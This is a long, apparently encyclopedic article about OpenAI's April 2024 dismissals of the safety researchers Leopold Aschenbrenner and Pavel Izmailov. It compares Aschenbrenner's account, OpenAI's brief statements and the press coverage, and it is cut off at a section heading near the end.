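# OpenAI's 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

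## The two dismissals and the company around them

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on the safety of future AI systems, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a harmless planning document, and that OpenAI fired him over it instead of warning him because he had earlier complained to the board about weak security. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Izmailov appears never to have discussed the matter in public.

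Almost every detail of how and why the firing happened comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious stake in how it is told. OpenAI also has a stake and has said much less. Few facts are independent of both, and most of those come from the first news report.

### The report in The Information

The news came from The Information, a subscription technology news site. Its reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, relied on one unnamed "person with knowledge of the situation" and wrote that it was unclear what information the two men had leaked. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, summarised the story on 12 April and got no immediate response from OpenAI. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, The Information also said the sackings followed an internal investigation.

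So the public had two names and an accusation without details. Aschenbrenner has since confirmed that OpenAI fired him, and the company has acknowledged his "separation". The claim that Izmailov was dismissed still seems to rest on that one anonymous source.

Other outlets filled the gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* wondered whether the leak concerned Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that had reached the press in November 2023. The argument was that Q* was the only big recent leak and that the two men's jobs fitted it. That is a guess from job descriptions, and nothing published since supports it. (Aschenbrenner's own account concerns a quite different document.)

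Gizmodo made a smaller but more consequential change, writing that both men had leaked "to journalists" and crediting The Information. But the passage in which Woo and Palazzolo set out the allegation doesn't name a recipient. Even without that wording, most readers who hear that an employee leaked will assume it was to a reporter. Aschenbrenner said the recipients were three researchers outside the company whom he had asked for feedback.

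### The superalignment team and its two members

OpenAI set up the superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike as the team's leaders. The company gave them four years to solve the problem and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

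The standard method of controlling models at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Aschenbrenner explained in a June interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), that people cannot usefully rate work they cannot follow, such as a million lines of complex code. The team was therefore looking for a successor method.

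Its first paper came out in December 2023, four months before the firings. It proposed an experiment that researchers could run without waiting for superhuman AI. They had a weak model supervise the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves, and tested whether the strong model could outperform its supervisor. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov were among the paper's twelve authors, as were Sutskever and Leike, who led the team.

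Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15, and graduated as valedictorian at 19. After some economics research, he joined the Future Fund, a charitable foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in November 2022, and Aschenbrenner went to OpenAI in 2023. The Information called him a researcher there, while The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story, called him a technical program manager.

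The Information also called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever, without explaining how. Part of the connection was that Sutskever ran his team. Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Sutskever had backed his promotion a few months before the firing and had said something like OpenAI was lucky to have him.

After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, would arrive within a few years. He then started an investment fund based on the same predictions. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, put the fund's size at $1.5 billion. It grew to about $45 billion before losing most of that in July 2026.

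### November 2023 and what followed

A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board can remove the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within three days, 745 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and apologised for his part in the removal. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under a largely new board.

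Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter, though he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had been pressured to. By then he thought the board should probably go because it had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that only about eight people had held out. Based on the published count, up to about 25 may not have signed. Either way, Aschenbrenner was in a small and conspicuous minority, though it included Leike.

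Before Altman got his board seat back, he agreed to an inquiry by two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale. They found in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board that month. The Information reported the two dismissals a few weeks later and described them as among the first staffing changes to become public since his return.

There is little public evidence that the restored chief executive was clearing out people who had sided against him, though the order of events and The Information's headline, which picked out an "Ally of Sutskever", both suggest it. Woo and Palazzolo did not describe Izmailov as anyone's ally. Leike had also refused to sign the letter, and he stayed until he chose to resign. The best evidence for a purge is Aschenbrenner's statement that an OpenAI lawyer asked him, before the firing, what he had been up to during the November events.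 If he reported the question correctly, the company still cared about the matter, but this does not show that his answer led to his firing.

Sutskever and Leike both left on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) grouped their exits with those of Aschenbrenner and two other researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, as a run of safety departures. The people on that list had little in common beyond their field. Kokotajlo said he had resigned because he had lost confidence in the company, while Sutskever said as he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Aschenbrenner was the only one accused of leaking. Hetzner did not mention Izmailov.

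### What is public about Izmailov

There is little public information about Izmailov. He earned his doctorate at New York University (NYU) and, according to his profile on the staff directory The Org, worked at OpenAI from June 2023 to May 2024. He started on the superalignment team, but by the time his dismissal was reported he had moved to reasoning, work on getting language models to solve hard problems in steps. The May end date is slightly odd because his dismissal was in the news by 12 April. A notice period or an error in the profile could explain the gap, but no source confirms either.

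According to the same profile, Izmailov started at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, in May 2024. His speaker biography for a workshop, *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), lists work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which came out some months after he left OpenAI. He is now also an assistant professor at NYU.

Izmailov had very probably arranged his professorship at NYU before OpenAI dismissed him, which suggests that he did not take it as a retreat from industry after a bad experience. On an old version of his website, he still gave OpenAI as his employer and listed talks only up to March 2024, but already announced that he would join NYU in autumn 2025. An NYU faculty list at one point gave his start date as a year earlier.

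None of these pages mentions a leak or a firing. Izmailov's current site says only that he "previously" worked at OpenAI. NYU's engineering school, Tandon, introduced him as someone who had worked at "such major companies as OpenAI and Anthropic". In January 2026 he discussed his career on The MAD Podcast, in the episode *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026). One chapter covers his path to the superalignment team and another compares the cultures of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither the episode's description nor its chapter titles mention how he left OpenAI.

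Neither Izmailov nor OpenAI seems ever to have said what he allegedly disclosed, to whom, or whether he disputes the allegation. His silence is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI was then asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticise the company. It is unknown whether Izmailov signed one, and he may just have preferred to get on with his work. Anthropic's decision to hire him suggests that it did not think the allegation disqualifying, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what it had heard.

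This gap in the record also matters for Aschenbrenner's case. If OpenAI fired Izmailov over the same document, or after the same search of staff files, then Aschenbrenner's complaint to the board cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody has said that Izmailov made such a complaint. If the cases were unrelated, Izmailov's firing does not help explain Aschenbrenner's. The Information reported both firings in one story, but Aschenbrenner does not mention Izmailov in his account of being fired.

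### The security memo and the preparedness document

Aschenbrenner wrote two documents in 2023 that press reports have often run together.

In his security memo, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI's defences were "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) He says he showed the memo to colleagues and some of the leadership, and later to a couple of board members, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

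The preparedness document was a brainstorm about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner says he sent it to three outside researchers for comment and that OpenAI called this the leak.

NDTV confused the brainstorming document with the security memo. Its article reported that OpenAI had explicitly told Aschenbrenner he was fired for leaking the brainstorming document, but supported this by quoting his remark about the security memo. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* distinguished between them. Patel also confused them during the interview, when he began to say that OpenAI had treated the board as an outsider and the memo as part of the leak. Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying the leak allegation was "just about that document I shared for feedback".

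Directors are entitled to hear about their company's security, so sending them the memo was not a leak. It was closer to whistleblowing, in which someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger to a person who can act on it. Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising such a concern. If Aschenbrenner describes the human resources warning correctly, it already looks like retaliation in this everyday sense, whether or not it meets the legal definition.

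Aschenbrenner shared the preparedness document to get comments on his ideas and had no wrongdoing to report, so sharing it was not whistleblowing. Whether it was a leak depends on what the document contained and what OpenAI allowed its staff to share.

Both documents involve a suspected pretext, a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. Aschenbrenner describes a slightly different and odder case, in which OpenAI hid the reason from his colleagues but not from him. He says the company told its employees about the leak, but told him to his face that the earlier warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

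### Timeline, July 2023 to July 2024

Aschenbrenner gave no calendar dates for his part of the story, so those dates are inferred from passing remarks in his interview with Patel. They seem to have recorded it in the second half of May 2024, because Patel mentioned Sutskever's and Leike's departures as news from the previous week.

| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team. | Documented, in OpenAI's announcement. |
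| 2023, month unknown | Aschenbrenner writes the security memo. | Inferred: in 2024 he said "last year". |
| Some weeks after the memo, or later | He sends the memo to board members and receives the warning. | Inferred. Nothing fixes whether this came before or after the board changed in November. |
| About September 2023 | He writes the preparedness document. He then shares it, on a date he does not give. | Inferred: he put the writing "a couple of months" after the team's launch, and said the document was over six months old when OpenAI questioned him. |
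| 17–22 November 2023 | The board removes Altman, most of the staff sign the letter, and Altman returns. | Documented. |
| March 2024 | Altman rejoins the board. | Documented, in The Information among others. |
| Early April 2024 or shortly before | A lawyer questions Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI fires him. | Inferred. He said "a bit over a month ago", but the press had the story by 12 April, so the gap was probably nearer six weeks. |
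| By 12 April 2024 | The Information reports both dismissals. | Documented, by the date of Hemmadi's summary. |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave. | Documented, by Hetzner. |
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner gives his account in public. | Documented, by Dwarkesh Podcast. |
| 4–5 July 2024 | The New York Times reports an early-2023 hack of OpenAI and describes the security memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure. | Documented, in the reprint in The Star. |

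## Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner seems to have described his firing in detail only once, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. The conversation lasted about four and a half hours, mostly on AGI and the rivalry with China, with about fifteen minutes on the firing. Patel introduced him as a friend. The episode came out the day Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, and he also used it to present his new investment firm, so he had reason to win over listeners as well as correct the record. Goldman repeated his version in a 2025 article, for which Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

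Patel asked about the leak, so Aschenbrenner described the preparedness document first, then went back to the security memo, where the trouble had started.

### The memo reaches the board

Aschenbrenner says the colleagues and leaders who first read the security memo mostly found it helpful. If so, OpenAI's leaders had no major objection to the memo as long as it stayed among them.

A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", which he does not identify. It worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he says, leadership made it very clear to him that they were unhappy he had sent it. He says the board had "apparently" hassled leadership about security, which suggests that he heard about the board's reaction from someone else.

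HR then warned Aschenbrenner for taking the memo to the board, which he says was the only formal ground for the warning. He says the HR employee also told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

In the interview he described the memo as about "foreign actors" in general, but according to the New York Times story in The Star, he argued in it that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The reference to China makes the HR employee's alleged remark easier to understand, though not much easier to defend. The remark would make more sense if the memo had proposed extra checks on Chinese colleagues, but Aschenbrenner mentioned no such proposal.

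Aschenbrenner repeatedly raised security concerns. He says managers would tell him security was their number one priority, then decline to spend serious resources or accept trade-offs for even basic measures. He also pressed the leadership to keep OpenAI's public commitments, and asked whether building the core infrastructure for AGI with "authoritarian dictatorships" was consistent with the company's mission or the national interest.

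One of those commitments was the 20% of computing power for superalignment. He told Patel that OpenAI had used the promise to recruit people and then broken it. He was willing to debate whether 20% was the right amount, but he objected that the company had made the promise precisely because something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and had then put more urgent work first.

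### The lawyer's questions and the search

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI pulled him aside for a talk with a lawyer, which he says "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked about:

- his views on AI progress and on AGI
- how much security AGI would call for
- whether the government should be involved in it
- whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company
- what he had been up to during the November 2023 board events.

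Nothing on this list concerns a leak, but Aschenbrenner described it as "the kinds of questions" he got, so it may leave some out. The question about loyalty covered his whole team, and so by implication Sutskever and Leike.

Aschenbrenner says that after the interview, the investigators talked to a couple of his colleagues, then told him he was fired. He says they found the leak by going through all of his "digital artifacts", the files and messages from his time at OpenAI.

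He is vague about when the search took place. One of the charges against him was that he could not at first remember who had received the preparedness document, so somebody must have asked him about it before the dismissal. The investigators may already have had the document when the lawyer interviewed him, in which case the interview looks more like part of a leak inquiry. Or they may have found it afterwards and questioned him again, in a conversation he left out, in which case they seem to have singled him out first and then looked for an offence.

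### The four grounds

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him four grounds for the dismissal.

1. He had leaked the preparedness document by sending it to three outside researchers. This was the main charge, and the one OpenAI gave its employees. He replies that people at the company shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time, and that he had checked the document for anything sensitive before he sent it.

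2. He had been "unforthcoming" in the investigation, because he did not at first remember who had received the document, only that he had discussed its ideas with some outside researchers. He says he had spent a single day on it, more than six months earlier, and that it "simply didn't stick". He also points out that he had shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, which is a poor way to hide something.

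3. He had engaged on policy in a way the company did not like. OpenAI cited conversations with a couple of external researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would end up as a government project. It also cited a direct message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months before. He says he was discussing this view with lots of people in the field, and thought that talking about the future of AGI at such a high level was well within OpenAI's norms.

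4. He already had the HR warning for sending the security memo to board members.

He told Patel that he had since discussed this with a few dozen former colleagues, whom he did not name, and that their universal reaction was "that's insane".

### "A firing and not a warning"

Aschenbrenner's most serious claim about OpenAI is that the company said outright that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner replied, "The warning I'd gotten for the security memo". He gave the same explanation when Patel returned to the point a few minutes later.

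On Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI dismissed him for the two incidents together, treating his taking the memo to the board as a first offence and the document as a second. Many employers give a warning for a first offence and dismiss for a second. The memo had brought only a warning, and he understood that the document would have too if his record had been clean.

Aschenbrenner also said, more strongly, that OpenAI told him he would not have been fired "if not for the security memo". This is compatible with his other version, because without the memo there would have been no earlier warning, and without the warning there would have been no dismissal. He called the memo "a major reason" for the dismissal, but he did not say that OpenAI fired him for the memo alone.

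Much of the press coverage lost this distinction. Transformer's headline had Aschenbrenner saying that OpenAI fired him for raising security concerns to the board, although the article called the episode a contributing factor. Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo the real reason for his dismissal. According to the Times story in The Star, he argued that the dismissal was "politically motivated", a phrase he did not use when he described the firing to Patel. He may well believe all of this, and his account to Patel can be read that way. But by that account, OpenAI said that an earlier warning had raised the penalty for a later offence.

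### The exit agreement

Aschenbrenner left without his equity. Companies like OpenAI pay employees partly in equity that they come to own over several years, usually starting on a date known as the cliff. He says he was just short of his. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement. He refused, and told Patel that "freedom is priceless".

Patel described the agreement as one that stopped people from making the kind of statements about AGI and OpenAI that Aschenbrenner was making on the podcast. He asked whether somebody who had signed it could have given the same interview. Aschenbrenner said "Quite possibly not", and added that he didn't know. Assuming Patel had the terms right, Aschenbrenner would have given no public account at all if he had taken the money.

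Unlike Aschenbrenner, other departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign OpenAI's agreements. He thought it "pretty rough" to make people sign to keep vested equity, but acknowledged that a severance agreement might be different. His own case was closer to severance, because OpenAI was offering him something he did not yet own.

### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner was fairly mild about his firing. He said he had upset some people, was "probably annoying at times with the security stuff", and could have been more diplomatic and politically savvy. Later in the interview, Patel praised him for making a fuss when richer and more senior colleagues had kept quiet. He answered that he might just have been naive about how big companies work. He called himself "a bit of a speech deontologist", meaning that he believes in saying what he thinks, whatever the effect.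 Friends tell him he should weigh the consequences more.

A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to be "astringent" in meetings or to anger his superiors, to a degree the researcher found alarming. A former employee remembered him as "a bit abrasive". Both spoke anonymously. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI in the same period, saw a benefit in the same trait. His proposal for marking ChatGPT's output so that people could recognise it as machine-made was languishing until Aschenbrenner announced that he would take responsibility for pushing it.

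Aschenbrenner told Patel that he and an earlier boss, Bankman-Fried, also did not get along by the end, because he had said that some of the biosecurity grants Bankman-Fried liked were not cost-effective.

His larger concession was that OpenAI had "no obligation to keep me on staff". His views and the company's had begun to diverge on important issues. He said it would have been reasonable and amicable for OpenAI to tell him that it was going in a different direction, no longer trusted him to toe the company line, and wanted to part ways.

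So his grievance is much more about how OpenAI removed him and the reason it gave than about losing the job. This is slightly in tension with his account of the lawyer's interview, because if a company may reasonably part with a researcher it no longer trusts to follow its line, it may presumably ask him about his loyalty first. Aschenbrenner didn't address this, though he could answer that a company that wants to dismiss someone for disagreeing should say so rather than tell his colleagues that he leaked.

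### What his supporters infer

Transformer wrote that Aschenbrenner's account made it sound as if OpenAI had been looking for a reason to fire him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case for that reading in *OpenAI #8* (June 2024). Mowshowitz is not a follower of Aschenbrenner. In *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he thanked him for his courage but called him "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about the chances of keeping advanced AI under control, and worried that Aschenbrenner's investment firm might make matters worse. But he was also already a harsh critic of OpenAI, and of Altman in particular.

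The argument starts from the order of events. Aschenbrenner annoyed the leadership by going to the board, and months later a lawyer questioned him about his opinions and his loyalty. The company read everything he had written at work and came back with an old brainstorming document, a lapse of memory and some conversations about policy. Zvi called this a "fishing expedition". He reasoned that if this was the worst OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner had been far more careful than Zvi would expect of a typical employee at an AI company. In that case the leak was "at best a pretext", and the real offence was telling the board about a danger it ought to have known about.

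Aschenbrenner argued that if the talks with outsiders did break the rules, that would be worse, because OpenAI would then have a policy of firing people for discussing facts about safety with colleagues elsewhere, even when the facts weren't confidential.

Zvi saw two further motives. He noted that a large share of the people who had not signed the letter of November 2023 were gone about six months later, and he read Aschenbrenner's firing as partly a punishment for insufficient loyalty to Altman, though he allowed that the others might simply have felt unwelcome and left. He also doubted that the firing came just before the cliff by coincidence, since OpenAI could then use the equity to get a signature. Aschenbrenner did not make that accusation. The argument from the order of events is stronger because it relies only on the questions, the search and the remark about the earlier warning,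 all of which Aschenbrenner says he witnessed or heard from OpenAI.

In places, Zvi's summary goes beyond what Aschenbrenner said in the interview. Zvi wrote that OpenAI did not respond to the memo, but Aschenbrenner said that its first readers, some of them in the leadership, mostly found it helpful. Zvi also began his list of events with the refusal to sign the letter and put the memo after it, though Aschenbrenner never put them in that order. Finally, Zvi wrote that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that the policy conversations were normal at OpenAI, but Aschenbrenner said only that a few dozen were shocked by the firing.

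Zvi acknowledged the larger weakness, which was that readers had "only Leopold's side of the story" and did not know what was missing from it or which parts might be inaccurate. His harshest conclusions depend on Aschenbrenner's statements being true, and often on their being complete. He gave some weight to OpenAI's silence, noting that he had seen no denial more than a week after the interview.

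## OpenAI's account

OpenAI's longest public statement about the dismissals is three sentences that a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, gave to the New York Times for its July 2024 story about the hack. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* carried the fullest version. Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that "this did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, but she did not say why he was dismissed.

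OpenAI seems never to have said publicly that either man leaked anything. The accusation became public through an unnamed source in The Information, and then through Aschenbrenner himself. Goldman wrote that OpenAI fired him "officially citing" a leak, but quoted no official.

### What OpenAI said, and to whom

| Date | Who spoke, and to whom | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | The company, to its employees, according to Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast | It had fired him for leaking. When he and others asked what the leak was, it named the preparedness document. |
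| 12 April 2024 | The Logic asked for comment, according to Hemmadi | No immediate reply. |
| About 5 June 2024 | Transformer asked for comment | No reply. |
| June or early July 2024 | An unnamed spokesperson, to Business Insider, according to NDTV | The issues he raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work. |
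| 4 July 2024 | Bourgeois, to the New York Times | His concerns did not lead to his separation. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims, including those about its security. |

OpenAI's replies to Business Insider and the Times contain an identical sentence, so the company probably worked from one prepared text. None of these statements mentions Izmailov. Altman had not explicitly commented on the firings when The Decoder covered them in April, and he seems not to have done so since.

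The first row comes from Aschenbrenner, but it is one of the more reliable parts of his account, because hundreds of people would have known he was wrong if OpenAI had told its staff something else. His account of what the company said when he pressed it further is harder to check. He says he asked which information in the document was confidential, and that OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028.

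The outside evidence of a leak inquiry is weaker than early coverage suggested. In April, Silicon UK reported an internal investigation and credited The Information, but the investigation Woo and Palazzolo mention in their report on the firings is the board's inquiry into Altman. Silicon UK may have confused the two, in which case Aschenbrenner is the only source for any inquiry into him.

OpenAI has added nothing of substance since July 2024. Goldman's 2025 profile repeated the company's earlier statements. Several OpenAI leaders testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but the case concerned whether Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the original charity by building a business on it. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's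 Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Nothing about the 2024 dismissals seems to have come out of the trial.

### What it denied and what it left alone

OpenAI's main denial is that it dismissed Aschenbrenner for raising concerns. According to NDTV, its reply to Business Insider covered concerns he raised with the board as well as internally. Including the board is relevant because he says HR warned him for sharing the memo with it.

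The denial is narrower than some readers took it to be. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that OpenAI had told the Times the dismissal "was not connected with that memo". Bourgeois said only that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not "lead to" it. A company could say the same without quite lying if it fired someone over a document but let an earlier warning decide the penalty.

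Bourgeois was more specific about the hack, saying that OpenAI had dealt with it and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. This appears to rebut the Times, which had written that he sent his memo to the board after the breach and had alluded to the breach on the podcast. But he told Patel that the "major security incident" happened a few weeks after he had shown the memo to colleagues, when he must already have been an employee. Either Aschenbrenner got the order wrong, or he was describing a second incident that OpenAI has not disclosed, in which case OpenAI's most concrete correction concerns a different event. And the board's knowledge of one past hack would not settle whether the company's defences were good enough, which was the subject of the memo.

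OpenAI has never specifically addressed:

- the HR warning, or the alleged remark that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist
- the alleged statement that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo
- the lawyer's questions about loyalty and the November 2023 board events
- the search of his files and messages
- the offer of equity in return for signing the exit agreement.

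OpenAI did say that it disagreed with "many" of Aschenbrenner's claims, which could include any of these. Goldman wrote that the company also disagreed with him about the circumstances of his departure. If OpenAI told her this, it has disputed his account of the firing in general terms, but the words she and others quoted refer only to claims about "our work".

### The case for firing him

OpenAI has not argued its case in public, so anyone who wants the strongest version has to piece it together, mostly from facts Aschenbrenner supplied.

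Aschenbrenner had access to sensitive plans, and he sent an internal document about preparing for AGI to three people outside the company. He doesn't say that he asked for permission. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster and decided himself that the rest was harmless. He may have been right, but an employee sees only part of what a company is protecting, and may not know what someone with other information could learn from a line in a planning document. A rule that let employees share whatever they judged harmless would stop them from sharing only what they knew was harmful.

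The hack strengthens this argument. According to the Times story in The Star, the hacker stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. So OpenAI had already lost secrets through its staff's informal writing, and a brainstorming document is much the same kind of writing. Aschenbrenner was also telling the board that the company was too easy to steal from. If OpenAI had taken his advice, it would presumably have become stricter about what employees shared outside the company, and his own document would have been an obvious thing to ask about.

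He could answer that his memo was about model weights and key algorithmic secrets, and that the document contained neither. He could add that OpenAI had been fairly relaxed about the hack. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and that they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Keeping quiet about a theft is different from letting employees give out internal material, so the company's positions are not contradictory, but it is a little odd to take that view of stolen design details and then fire somebody over a planning document.

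Aschenbrenner could not at first say who had received the document. A company that thinks confidential material has got out needs those names first, so that it can find out how far the material went. Zvi argued that this was no offence because Aschenbrenner had shared a Google Doc, and the names were easy to retrieve. But that means Aschenbrenner could have retrieved them too. Whether he should have depends on whether the lawyer gave him a chance to look, and neither side has said.

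The last part of the case is that Aschenbrenner already had a formal warning. Patel, trying to present OpenAI's side, suggested that he had gone outside the regular chain of command, and thought "there might be a point there". On this view, HR objected only to how he raised the issue. The remark about racism also has a charitable explanation, since an HR employee who heard a colleague warn about Chinese spies might well have worried about what it would mean for Chinese staff. The Star's article points out that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this came with some risks it had to figure out.

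But that explains the remark better than it explains the warning. A company can ask its staff to raise problems with their managers first. A formal warning for telling directors about a security risk is much harder to defend. If the warning was wrong, there was no first offence, and OpenAI's remaining grounds are an unauthorised document and a lapse of memory. Those could justify some penalty, but whether they justify dismissal depends on what the document contained and how OpenAI treated other people who did the same.

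Some of Aschenbrenner's colleagues considered him careless with secrets. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard it. Both men denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false". Goldman wrote that the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing. Still, the researchers' comments suggest that opinion inside OpenAI was less uniform than the "universal reaction" Aschenbrenner described to Patel.

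### Achiam's one red line

The best general defence of strictness about leaks came from Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI. He was speaking for himself in June 2024 about an open letter, not the dismissals. The letter asked AI companies not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks when other channels have failed. Zvi quoted Achiam's argument at length.

Achiam thought that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions. He wrote that people at these companies had always been free to worry publicly about AI, and even to discuss the probability that it would end in disaster. Company leaders had supported this, he said, although a business has plenty of reasons to dislike it. In return, they asked for one thing: "don't break trust! Don't share confidential info."

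If safety staff broke that rule whenever their consciences told them to, Achiam expected their colleagues to stop confiding in them. Product teams would not invite someone to a sensitive meeting if that person might later block a launch or attack it in public. The safety staff would then know less about the company's work and have less influence over it. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection, but thought the letter asked for far too much.

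Amanda Askell, of Anthropic, replied that teams there had sought her out for launch discussions because they wanted to hear ethical concerns. She said they knew she might delay or stop a launch, and trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good answer to Achiam's prediction about meetings, but it concerns objections raised inside the company, not sharing colleagues' documents with outsiders.

Zvi agreed with part of Achiam's case. He takes confidentiality very seriously and thought the letter's last demand went too far. But he doubted that OpenAI had only one red line. He wrote that its current employees did not act in public as if they could express views close to his own.

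Achiam's rule supports the leak charge against Aschenbrenner, provided that the document was confidential, but not the complaint that he had engaged on policy in a way the company disliked. His prediction of a government AGI project was a general opinion about the future of AI, the kind of talk Achiam said was allowed. If OpenAI held that prediction against him, the company had a second red line, and Achiam's description of the bargain made it sound more permissive than it was.

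### Why the company said so little

Employers rarely publish what they find when they investigate an employee, for ordinary reasons. An ex-employee can sue over a false accusation of leaking, and the company might then have to prove the accusation in court. Its statements can also become evidence in a suit over the dismissal, where changing reasons may look like a pretext. OpenAI had some reason to expect a suit, since Zvi was publicly urging Aschenbrenner to consult a lawyer. A lawyer had also conducted the interview, so OpenAI might have lost the right to keep related legal advice private if it had published what came out of it. Colleagues who speak to investigators usually expect discretion too, and a company cannot easily explain why a passage was secret without revealing more confidential information.

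Telling employees why a colleague was fired is less risky than telling the press, because American defamation law generally gives an employer more room to speak to people with a legitimate interest in the matter. Telling them that a colleague was fired for leaking also discourages others from leaking. This could explain why OpenAI reportedly gave its employees a reason that it never gave the press.

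A company would probably have said about as much as OpenAI did whether its case was strong or weak. Zvi gave weight to the lack of any denial in the first week or so, but OpenAI later denied the central charge about its motive. It also had reason not to answer Aschenbrenner's claims one by one, since readers would have taken silence on any of them as an admission.

OpenAI's silence about the "firing and not a warning" remark is a bit more telling than the rest. It could have denied in one sentence that anyone told Aschenbrenner this, without revealing anything about the document or the investigation. Bourgeois did correct him on the hack, where the company thought the facts supported it. The silence is still weak evidence that someone at OpenAI made the remark, since lawyers often advise against even a short denial when a lawsuit is possible.

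Aschenbrenner calls the preparedness document harmless but seems never to have published it, though the confidentiality terms of his old job may prevent him from doing so.

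## Was the shared document a leak?

A leak means giving a company's confidential information to someone who isn't authorised to have it. Whether Aschenbrenner did that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives for investigating him.

### What the document contained

Aschenbrenner's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast is the only source for the contents of the preparedness document. He wrote it around September 2023, and he said the ideas were his own.

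Before Aschenbrenner sent the document to the three outside researchers, whom he hasn't named, he removed a reference to a future cluster, a large group of chips for training AI models. He left in a link to internal slides, but nobody outside the company could open it. A dead link can still reveal a little, such as the title of a presentation, but by his account OpenAI did not complain about the link.

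Aschenbrenner says the one line OpenAI called confidential was about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". This is his paraphrase of OpenAI's reply, and the document's exact wording could matter a lot.

The line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 may have given only Aschenbrenner's opinion that OpenAI ought to plan for it, or it may have disclosed that the company was already doing so. The second seems more likely, because he defended the line by saying that the team had already published a four-year planning horizon, when he could have said that it was only his opinion.

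The remark about preparedness is harder to interpret. It sounds like a complaint that OpenAI had a date in mind for AGI but none for the precautions that should come before it. But he might have been describing a deliberate choice by the company, or even advising against fixed dates.

### Was the AGI date already public?

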